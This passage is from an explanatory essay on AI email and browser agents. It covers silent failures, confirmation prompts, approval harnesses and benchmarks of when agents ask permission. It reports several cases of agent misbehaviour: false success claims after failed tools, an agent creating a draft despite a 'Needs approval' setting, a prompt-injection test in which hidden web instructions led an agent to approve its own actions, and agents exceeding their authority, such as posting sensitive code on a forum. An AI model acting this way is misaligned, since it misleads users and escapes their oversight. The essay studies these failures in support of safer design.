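Designers who cannot change the tool can still change the model's instructions. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a status line before answering, marking retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" if the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Instructions that only asked the model to verify the result, without naming a failure state, left the rate between 4.5% and 6.5%. Ordinary software can also read the status line and stop the task if retrieval failed.

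This looks like a cheap and nearly complete solution, but other experiments suggest that it depends on the fault being visible. Each row below compares agents with and without an added instruction:

| Added instruction | What the tool returned | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State "OK" or "FAILED" first (Sethi and colleagues) | An error or a visibly unusable reply, in most cases | Dishonest replies | 14.1% | 0.87% |
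| Never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | "Permission denied" | False answers | 15% | 6% |
| Never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | Part of the data | False answers | 38% | 40% |
| Check each result (Kraishan) | A plausible wrong value | Problems noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Be cautious (Dip and colleagues) | A plausible wrong count | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 73.3% |

The instruction can help when a model receives "#Zx!!" instead of a balance, because the model can detect the error, but not when it receives half the rows of a table with no sign that the rest are missing. The studies used different wordings and models, so the table cannot prove this explanation, but all five rows fit it.

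If the reply doesn't show the defect, someone has to check the work itself. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested a rule that makes the agent measure its work before saying it is finished. Four models wrote code for mechanical parts, such as a plate with four holes, from written specifications. The researchers counted a silent failure when the part was a valid solid and the agent declared it done, but at least one dimension or feature was wrong.

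When the models wrote the code in a single pass, 14.1% of attempts failed silently (22 of 156). In the other arrangement, the harness built the part, returned its measurements and did not accept "done" until the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 3.2% (5 of 156), and the share of completion claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%.

Most of the improvement came from the rule about when an agent may claim completion. Agents that received the same measurements but could claim completion before seeing those for their final version still produced 14 silent failures in 156 attempts. An equivalent harness for an email assistant would reject "I've sent it" until the model has read the sent message back. The study covered only 13 tasks, though, and few everyday requests have results as easy to measure as the diameter of a hole.

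Checking an answer against the tool's output is less effective when that output is incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checked, for instance, whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool results. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the tool had returned partial data. The $32,000 revenue figure, for example, agreed with every row the agent received.

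Dip and colleagues got round this problem by having the harness ask the same API further questions. Suppose that an agent asks a catalogue how many of its liver samples come from women. If the catalogue works properly, its counts must satisfy a simple identity:

N(liver and women) + N(liver and not women) = N(liver)

With invented numbers, a working catalogue might return counts of 70, 50 and 120, where the first two add up to the third. A catalogue that ignores the second condition returns 120 every time. The first two counts then add up to 240 instead of 120, so the harness can detect that the count is unreliable without having the correct one.

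What the harness did after the test mattered more than the test itself. Without any protection, seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a fault. When the harness gave the models the count with a warning, they were still wrong in 70.1% of these runs. Many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning and gave the number anyway. Telling the models they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the suspect count and accepted only counts that had passed the test, the rate was 1.7%. In three newer commercial models, all versions of GPT-5.6, withholding the count reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

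This improvement came almost entirely from declining to answer. Under faults, the protected open models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on tasks without faults did not fall. The test also misses some faults. On six new types, written after the researchers had finalized the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Declining to answer is usually better than giving a wrong answer when an assistant is about to place an order based on a stock count, but it may not be when someone needs the number today.

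The remaining idea is confirmation by a second party who can see the result independently. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, only 3% of failures ended in a false success. There, the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system, while in the airline and retail parts only the agent could. It is hard to convince a customer that a phone is fixed when they can see it still has no signal. But Advani presents this as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from one setting with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

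The second party needs access to the result. Advani's judges had only the agent's transcript, and confident wording misled them. Rodrigues and colleagues also tested a setup in which the same model acted as planner, programmer and checker, and the checker received the part's measurements. This setup produced 4 silent failures in 156 attempts, about as few as the measuring rule, but it finished fewer parts. Ash's owner checked the result simply by opening the mailbox.

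### The same remedies applied to the Pike email

None of these remedies would have stopped the email to Rob Pike. Gmail had no error to report, and an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" would have produced a truthful "OK". The agent had already counted the messages in its sent folder before claiming completion, and there was no suspect value to withhold. A check by an independent second party would also have passed, since Pike himself could confirm that the email had arrived.

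The experiment with mechanical parts contains a small example of the same limit. A human engineer checked 81 of the parts and disagreed with the automatic measurements on 14. Ten of those disagreements were about a single bracket, whose specification could mean a base 40 mm or 48 mm deep. Measurement could give the part's exact depth but couldn't show which depth the customer meant.

A remedy for silent failures can cause unwanted actions. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sends every call twice and uses the second reply, which helps when a fault is brief. In their tests, it also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. Each repeat could return its own valid confirmation.

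To stop the Pike email, a check would have had to run before the agent clicked Send and compare the email with what the organisers wanted. There was time for this, because the email stayed in the browser window for about a minute after the agent noted, at 18:42, that it had typed the full text but not sent it.

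## The case for asking the user before each consequential action

The most direct way to check the email to Rob Pike would have been to show it to the organisers and ask whether to send it. Advocates of confirmation steps want assistants to ask before every consequential action, for two reasons.

One reason to ask is that only the user knows what the request meant. The user who wanted quotes never told ChatGPT whether the lawyers could know about one another, and the answer may not have been written down anywhere. A better model would guess right more often, but it would still have to guess. People also find it easier to recognise an unwanted email than to list in advance everything an email should avoid. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype built around human oversight. Mozannar and colleagues expect people to remain essential even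 as agents become more capable, partly to resolve ambiguities that nobody foresaw.

The other reason for asking is that the user is responsible for what the assistant does. The lawyers' email came from the user's address, and the user has to apologise for it. Advocates argue that whoever is responsible for an action should decide whether to take it. This would apply even to an assistant that always guessed correctly, because it would still be making commitments for someone who had not agreed to them.

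### Students who objected to an email they had requested

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how much users care about being asked. They had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. In one task, the agent had to use meeting notes and project files to write and send an email to a professor. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the student first. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including whether they wanted it to ask before acting.

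| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the email significantly more than any other task. When they described what had been most confusing or risky about it, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most rated the text as adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret," meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

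The students had technically given permission, since the task was to send an email. One of them acknowledged this but still wanted the agent to pause before sending, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." Asking an agent to send an email is weaker consent than approving the finished message, because there was no text to approve when the student made the request.

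The ratings alone don't show whether students objected to the unauthorised action or to poor work, because the email also had the lowest success score. The students' comments are better evidence that the missing preview was what bothered them. Pochampally and colleagues also argue that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders matter more to users than high stakes, since the graded submission produced little demand for approval. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student would still have had to submit it. The difference may show only that people want more control over actions than over advice, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't isolate the cause.

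All the students did the tasks in the same order, and none used a version of the agent that asked before acting. So the study shows that they wanted a confirmation step, but it doesn't show whether the step would have satisfied them or caught any mistakes.

Some objections can be addressed without a confirmation step. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it. They could have deleted the file in a second, so mentioning it in the agent's reply would probably have been enough.

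### What happens while the assistant waits

Suppose the harness must get approval for every email. When the model writes the call to email the three lawyers, the harness reads the tool's name and holds the call. It saves the call and the conversation so far, because the user may not answer until the next morning, and the program may have restarted by then. Magentic-UI regularly saves the state of its agents so that an interrupted session can resume. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, can keep a task waiting for confirmation after the user has turned off their computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

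The harness then shows the user the action and records the answer and exactly what was on the screen. If the user approves, the harness runs the saved call and gives the model the result. If the user refuses, it discards the call and tells the model that the user refused. Otherwise, the model might treat the refusal as a technical fault and try again.

An approval should cover only what the user saw. Suppose the user approves an email to one lawyer, and the model then adds a second address. If the harness has recorded only that the user approved "send_email", it will send the new version under the old approval. The harness can prevent most such changes by saving the call the user approved and running that, instead of asking the model to write it again.

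The harness can also compute a fingerprint of the email, a short code that in practice changes whenever the recipients, text or attachments change. It stores the fingerprint with the approval and computes it again just before sending. If the two codes differ, the approval lapses and the user has to see the new version.

The fingerprint has to cover an attachment's contents as well as its name, because someone could replace the document and keep the name "contract.pdf". A link to a shared document is harder to protect, since the document's owner can edit it after the user approves the email. The harness could attach a fixed copy instead. Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, a harness that repeats calls to guard against brief faults, like the one Dip and colleagues tested, could send an approved email twice.

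### Why it is not enough to tell the model to ask

A developer could just write "ask before sending any email" in the model's instructions, and the model would usually comply. But a harness that runs every call it receives would still let the model send an email without asking, or describe one email to the user and send another.

Even when a user sets a permission to require approval, a model may decide whether to ask. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). With a permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The technical record of the call listed approval as not required, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The researchers concluded that a model sometimes made this decision without telling the user, although they couldn't see inside the product.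 An unrequested draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee they would be asked first.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions. In a test of Magentic-UI with its protections turned off, Mozannar and colleagues used hidden instructions on a web page to get the agent to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. A harness that accepts any click on the approval button is therefore not secure if the agent can reach that button.

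### How Magentic-UI decides what to show

The harness can easily recognise a call to send_email. But many assistants also work through a web browser, where a call may specify only which button to click. That click could open a menu or place an order.

Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly, or never irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while actions that never are, such as scrolling, run immediately. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model uses the proposed action and the task history to determine whether the user needs to approve it.

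The model's instructions contain four questions:

- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of an important system?
- Could it have a significant effect on other users or outside parties?

If any answer is yes, the action needs approval. Examples in the instructions include a click that sends an email, submits a form or makes a purchase. A harmless web search needs no approval. If the model is unsure, it should require approval.

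Asking the user before each consequential action doesn't require the model to detect a mistake. In the lawyers' case, it would only need to identify that the next click sends an email, which is much easier than detecting that the recipients shouldn't see each other's names.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 attack scenarios, including fake browser updates and files with hidden instructions. No attack succeeded with the default protections. This is good evidence for the whole system but weak evidence for the model that decides when to ask. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's passwords or private files. In 17 of the 22 scenarios whose outcomes the paper describes, the agent stopped for the user's approval. In 14 of those 17, it had first changed its plan, and Magentic-UI asks users to approve new plans anyway. In another scenario, the agent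 printed system settings that often include secret keys, but the sandbox contained none.

None of the scenarios involved an ordinary misunderstanding like the lawyers' email. The paper also doesn't report how often the model let through an action that needed approval, or asked about one that didn't.

In one study, 12 people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium prices. Several wanted to approve payments, and one mentioned emails. But six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to reverse. People who would let the assistant judge when to ask are mainly concerned with whether a question is worth the interruption.

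### How often OpenAI's models ask when they should

OpenAI has published scores for its own models. It gives ChatGPT's models a confirmation policy in their instructions and trains them to follow it when they operate a computer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The three GPT-5.6 models scored as follows, with GPT-5.2 for comparison:

| Type of action | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 models |
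|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 |

The system card doesn't define the score. If it is the share of test cases in which the model asked when it should have, GPT-5.6 failed to ask in 1 to 2% of high-stakes messages and 6 to 7% of general cases. Those rates would be good for a trained behavior but poor for a mechanism meant to block every unapproved action. The newer models also did no better than GPT-5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, so these scores may not apply to its current models.

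A harness that holds every call to send_email for the user's approval doesn't depend on such a score. The score matters for actions in a browser, where the harness may be unable to predict what a click will do.

### What current products ask about

Operator, the OpenAI agent that bought the journalist's eggs, already had a confirmation feature. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists "confirmation prompts before critical actions" among its protections. The journalist's account suggests that the feature failed, or that Operator didn't classify a $31 grocery order as critical. When OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May 2025, it added training data on when to confirm and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025).

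OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode, which it has since discontinued in favour of ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. While agent mode was still available, Michael and Roesner found that in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, however, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and ChatGPT used it to open Gmail freely.

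ChatGPT Work now asks in the chat before its cloud browser does anything that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a payment or booking. It asks even if the user has already allowed it to visit the website. OpenAI suggests using the browser for tasks such as requesting quotes from businesses, which is almost exactly what the user with the three lawyers wanted. OpenAI's examples of commitments don't include requesting a quote, so the user can't be sure that ChatGPT would ask before sending a request through a website.

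Connected apps, such as Gmail, have separate settings. In some personal accounts, the approval prompt has an "Always allow" button, which turns off later prompts for supported actions. OpenAI doesn't offer that button in employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review.

Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email unless the user has chosen Auto mode. 9to5Google reported that Claude could send a reply "sight-unseen", which is possible only in Auto mode. In that mode, Claude sends the email without asking unless an automated check flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that this check "can miss risky actions". Users who want to see every email can choose Manual mode or, where available, set the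 tool to "Always ask". In company accounts, the owner decides whether employees may let Claude send without asking.

The Work assistant from Mistral, a French AI company, comes closest to following the rule that advocates of confirmation want. It waits for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*.

### An approval screen for the three lawyers

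A product can ask every time and still hide the mistake. The invented examples below all describe the same email, with three addresses in the "to" line:

| What the screen shows | What the user can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Allow ChatGPT to send an email with Gmail?" | Nothing about the recipients or the text |
| "Email Reyes, Lind and Okoro to request quotes?" | Who will get the request, but not whether they will get it together |
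| The full email, with all three addresses after "To:" | That it is a single email, if the user thinks about what the address line means |
| "Send one email to three people at different firms? Each will see the other two addresses." | The mistake itself |

The second version is the most misleading because it's accurate and specific, and it sounds just like what the user asked for. A user who imagined three separate emails would have no reason to refuse.

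The third version contains all the necessary information, and careful users would catch the problem. But in ChatGPT, TechRadar's tester had to click Details to see the exact email, and a user in a hurry could click Allow instead. Even the fourth version helps only if the user reads it, and people don't always read what they approve.

Ordinary software should write the warning in the fourth version, using the addresses in the call, because a model summarising its own action could repeat the misunderstanding behind it. A model that had treated a shared email as acceptable might well produce the second version. The software only needs to check whether the "To" and "Cc" fields contain addresses from several outside organisations and, if so, warn the user that the recipients will see one another's addresses.

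The screen should show the full text and attachments too, since they may also contain mistakes. Similarly, before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it explains what it will share, where the information will go and why, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

The user also needs a way to fix the problem. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted an option besides approving or rejecting an action. Here it could be a "Send separately" button. The harness would then prepare three emails and show them to the user before sending, because the user's approval of the first version doesn't cover them.

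A warning like this works only for mistakes that a designer has anticipated. No rule about addresses would have revealed that Rob Pike didn't want a thank-you note from a machine. A confirmation screen could have shown the organisers that the agent was about to write to a stranger, and they might have stopped it. But the agents sent hundreds of emails, so someone would have had to check hundreds of screens.

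### The view that assistants should only write drafts

Some people would go further and never let an assistant send anything. The assistant would save a draft, and the user would open the mail program, make any changes and press Send. This avoids the problem of matching an approval to the right version, because the user sends the version on the screen. If the user forgets about the draft, it isn't sent.

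Asking first also matches how many people say they want to use agents. Nine of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study expected to have the agent gather information and then to make the final decision themselves. One described the arrangement as "I'm the pilot and it will become co-pilot."

Users can already let Claude draft emails in Gmail without letting it send them. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists creating a draft as a separate tool from sending, replying and forwarding, and users can turn off individual tools. This limit is stronger if the mail service also blocks the assistant from sending.

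An assistant that must ask before acting can't finish the job alone. A user who wants it to answer routine questions overnight will find a folder of unsent replies in the morning. Asking first also works less well for some actions than for email. An assistant can fill a shopping cart and leave the order for the user to approve, but it can't hold the last free appointment by preparing a form, and someone else may take the slot before the user returns.

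Saving the lawyers' email as a draft would have delayed it but would not have warned the user that the lawyers would see one another's names. An assistant that shows a clear warning before sending could protect the user from this mistake better than one that leaves a draft.

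## The case for letting the assistant judge when to ask

An assistant that has to ask before every email will ask about both "Yes, 3 pm works for me" and a request to three competing lawyers. The user approves dozens of harmless messages to catch one bad one. Some designers would rather let the assistant decide which emails to ask about. A good human assistant knows which letters the employer will want to read before they go out, and posts the rest.

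Fixed rules can also stop the user in the wrong places. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. The instruction covers both moving a thumbnail to the trash, which is reasonable, and deleting it permanently, which is riskier. A rule that requires approval for every deletion interrupts the user even when a file is only going to the trash, while a rule that requires none lets the agent delete files permanently without asking. A designer can write separate rules for the two actions, but permanently losing a cache file matters much less than losing a thesis, so the list of rules keeps growing.

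### An email agent with two thresholds

Programmers tried to build this kind of judgement long before language models. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an email agent from the MIT Media Lab modelled on a personal assistant. A new assistant knows little about an employer's habits, but learns them by watching and gradually takes over more of the work. The agent recorded what its user did with each message, along with features such as the sender, recipients and keywords in the subject line.

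When a new message arrived, the agent looked up the most similar earlier ones, perhaps the closest five. It scored each possible action by how many of those messages the user had handled that way, giving closer matches more weight. The agent picked the action with the highest score and calculated its confidence in that choice. Confidence was high if the user had handled the similar messages in the same way and low if the user had handled them differently.

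The user set two thresholds for each type of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read later. A user could set a higher do-it threshold for actions harder to reverse.

*Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) describes a weakness in an agent design taken from a 1994 article by Maes. Suppose the agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another. When David Fleming writes about the hockey pool, the two folders score 2.27 and 2.20 in the paper's worked example, so the agent has very little confidence in either. It would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that.

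Fleming and Cohen wanted the agent to ask in such cases. Their version weighs how close the scores are, how important the actions are and how often it has recently interrupted the user. If the result exceeds the user's chosen "bother threshold", the agent opens a dialogue that offers both folders. Otherwise the question waits in a small box on the screen until the user has time for it.

The request to email three lawyers was ambiguous in much the same way. It would help to ask whether the user wants one message or three, but a box that offers only Allow and Deny doesn't let them choose.

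### Horvitz's calculation

A year later, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Microsoft researcher Horvitz (1999) worked out where such thresholds should lie. He described LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

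Horvitz gives each possible outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how good it is for the user. The following values are invented:

| | The user wants an appointment | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| LookOut asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, because of the interruption, and much better when the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of each choice is an average of the two columns, weighted by p and 1 − p:

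act: 1.0 × p + 0.0 × (1 − p)

ask: 0.9 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p)

do nothing: 0.2 × p + 1.0 × (1 − p)

The program should choose the option with the highest value. With these numbers, it should do nothing when p is below about 22%, act when p is above about 89%, and ask in between.

The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more annoying, so LookOut should require more certainty before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help is worse, so the threshold for acting falls. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

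LookOut worked under much easier conditions than a present-day assistant. It estimated the answer to a single question, using a text classifier that Horvitz initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Its mistakes were also easy to correct, since the user could edit the appointment before saving it or close the window. When LookOut could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant part of the calendar instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly as a general principle. An email assistant that is unsure could follow it by saving a draft.

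### A simple rule for asking

The calculation is simpler when the user has made a request and the assistant has one action ready. Let p be the chance that the user wants exactly this action, L the loss if they don't, and c the loss from interrupting them. Let r be the share of unwanted actions that the user stops when asked.

An assistant that acts without asking causes an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time and also suffers the unwanted actions they fail to stop:

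loss from acting = (1 − p) × L

loss from asking = c + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L

Asking is the better choice when its loss is smaller. Subtracting (1 − p) × (1 − r) × L from both sides leaves the condition for asking:

(1 − p) × r × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a question prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes. So the assistant should ask whenever p is below 1 − c / (r × L). This is Horvitz's comparison between asking and acting, without the option of doing nothing.

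Suppose we measure every loss in interruptions, so c is 1, and the user catches every unwanted action, so r is also 1. If moving an email to the trash by mistake is as bad for the user as five interruptions, the assistant should ask when it is less than 80% sure. If sending an unwanted email to an outsider is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, it should ask when it is less than 99.9% sure.

The eggs that Operator bought fall between these cases. If avoiding an interruption is worth a dollar to the user and an unwanted order costs $31, the threshold for ordering without asking is about 97% confidence that the user wants the order. Some people who ask an agent to find cheap eggs would be happy for it to order them, but surely not 97 out of 100.

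For outside email, this rule means asking almost every time. Even when the assistant is 95% sure an email is right, the rule treats sending it without asking as equivalent, on average, to 50 interruptions, while asking causes only one. Good judgement saves interruptions mostly on actions that are less harmful if wrong and easier to reverse.

In practice r is below 1, because people approve some actions they don't want. If the user stops only half of the unwanted emails, the threshold falls slightly, to 99.8%. If the user stops almost none, the rule favours acting without asking, but only because asking now prevents so few mistakes. The email is as risky as before, so the assistant would do better to save a draft or send nothing.

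This approach works only if p is accurate. If an assistant sets p at 99.95% for a group of emails when users want only 95% of them sent, it will send every one without asking and cause 50 times the loss that asking would have caused.

Such overconfidence is hard to rule out. Checking 3,000 emails and finding none unwanted is only just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 is unwanted. A user who sends ten emails a day through the assistant would need 300 days to send that many. Even then, the figure would be an average over mostly routine messages, so the user wouldn't learn much from it about an unusual request such as the one to the lawyers.

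### What changes a model's decision

Pochampally, who also led the study of students whose agent emailed a professor, built DelegationBench, a set of 156 short scenarios that tests how models decide whether to act. Each scenario has an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can take the action, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse.

Many tests combine requests for permission with requests for missing facts, but the two need different answers. An agent that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" needs permission. If there are two files called final_report.pdf and the agent asks "Which one do you mean?", it needs a fact, and it can't continue without it even if the user has approved everything in advance.

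Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 pm. In one version the user asked for the move, and in the other the user only asked the agent to report any conflicts. If a model responds differently to the two versions, the difference in the instruction should be the reason.

Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Each range below runs across the ten models:

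| Change within the pair | Change in how often models chose to act, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user did not request this action | −78.3 to −100 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65.0 |
| The action cannot be undone | −16.7 to −63.3 |
| Other people will see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 |

The models responded strongly when nobody had requested the action, but their responses changed little when other people would see the result. That exposure was the whole problem with the lawyers' email. The students in the earlier study most wanted the chance to approve the one task that ended with a message to another person.

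A smaller part of the benchmark supports the same conclusion. In a set of four scenarios about sending email, the models acted an average of one percentage point less often when the action had serious consequences. In a similar set about changing code, they acted 94 points less often.

These results cover few situations, because Pochampally built the pairs for each feature from only three families of scenarios. A later review also found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility changed something besides the intended feature, such as whether the task could succeed at all. The weak effect of visibility is therefore a reason to test email assistants for it, but not yet enough to conclude that it holds for models in general.

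Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on the label for 149 scenarios. The models chose the same response as the majority in 50.6% to 73.4% of these. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the scenarios in which the majority would have held back, compared with 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models also held back in 19% to 29% of the scenarios in which the majority would have acted.

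Agreement with the students is a poor measure of judgement, as Pochampally showed with a three-line program that only looks for certain words. The program agreed with the students in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models, although it had an unfair advantage because it was written after its author had seen the scenarios. Its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A developer who looked only at the agreement score could choose an assistant that ignores whether the user asked for the action.

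The wording of the question mattered too. Pochampally presented the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. A decision that changes that much with the wording can't rest on a stable estimate of what the user wants.

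### Models ask less when they act

In those tests, the model saw an action and judged it. Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to put a question to the user. All ten ended by asking for the user's approval or input less often than they had chosen to ask for permission when judging:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
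| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model when it was used as a judge, so it looked like the safest choice. But it almost never asked when it was used as an agent.

The comparison doesn't explain the drop, because the two tasks differed in several ways. When acting, a model had to construct its own action instead of seeing a proposed one, its answer had a different format, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Some of the drop could be harmless, because an agent that chooses its own action can choose one that needs no permission. But a developer can't predict how often a model will check with users from how cautiously it answers as a judge.

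Other researchers have found a similar gap for dangerous actions. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents knew about a risk, recognised it in a concrete situation and avoided it when acting. All the agents scored almost perfectly on knowledge, worse on recognition and worse still on action.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause inside three open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. The models still contained the information that an action was unsafe when they chose what to do. But when the researchers altered a model's internal state so that it judged more actions as ones to block, its preference for taking those actions changed much less than its judgments did. Alterations aimed directly at the action worked better. If this holds for commercial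 assistants, a model trained to judge emails very well could still send bad ones.

Pochampally also found that three of the models, when given written policies that settled whether to act or ask, decided correctly in 97.3% to 100% of cases, with acting and asking weighted equally. All six mistakes were needless questions. At 17 decision points adapted from a simulation of retail customer service, the three models made no mistakes and never attempted an unauthorised action.

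So these models can follow a clear rule about when to ask, but have trouble inferring one. A user can write an instruction such as "Ask me before you put people from different companies in one email," but only after foreseeing the problem. Such an instruction is also a fixed rule, which the assistant's judgement was supposed to replace, and unless software enforces it, it works only if the model follows it.

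An assistant that asks good questions needs a harness that lets the user reply in words. When an agent asked something, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then used the tool in 97.5% of cases where it had simply asked for permission, but in only 65.0% where it had offered an alternative and 33.3% where it had asked about timing. This is sensible, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "One email or three?"

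### Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents work without enforced limits. They collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions would exceed the user's authority.

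In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, which the agent has permission to read but not to post on. In one run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have given the run full marks.

Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2% of them. The rate varied from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed on 97.

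Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around known cases of overstepping and added pressures that encourage it, so their results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. The everyday rate could be far lower. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other cases of overstepping.

In the study, agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so completing the task did not mean they had stayed within bounds. They overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

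The agents also did not clearly take account of the possible loss, which is L in the rule for asking. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when this would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped more often under pressures that can arise in ordinary work (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The lawyers' email belongs with the ordinary cases.

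Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user something before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. This suggests that asking may help, but agents that are more careful in general might both ask more and overstep less. The 14.0% is still high, given that the simulated user refused any unauthorised action the agents proposed, but an agent can ask about one action and overstep with another.

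### When the right action is none

An assistant should sometimes stop even when the user has clearly requested the action. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that a window seat is available before cancelling. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw leading models cancel first, find no suitable seat, and then tell the traveller that the rebooking had failed.

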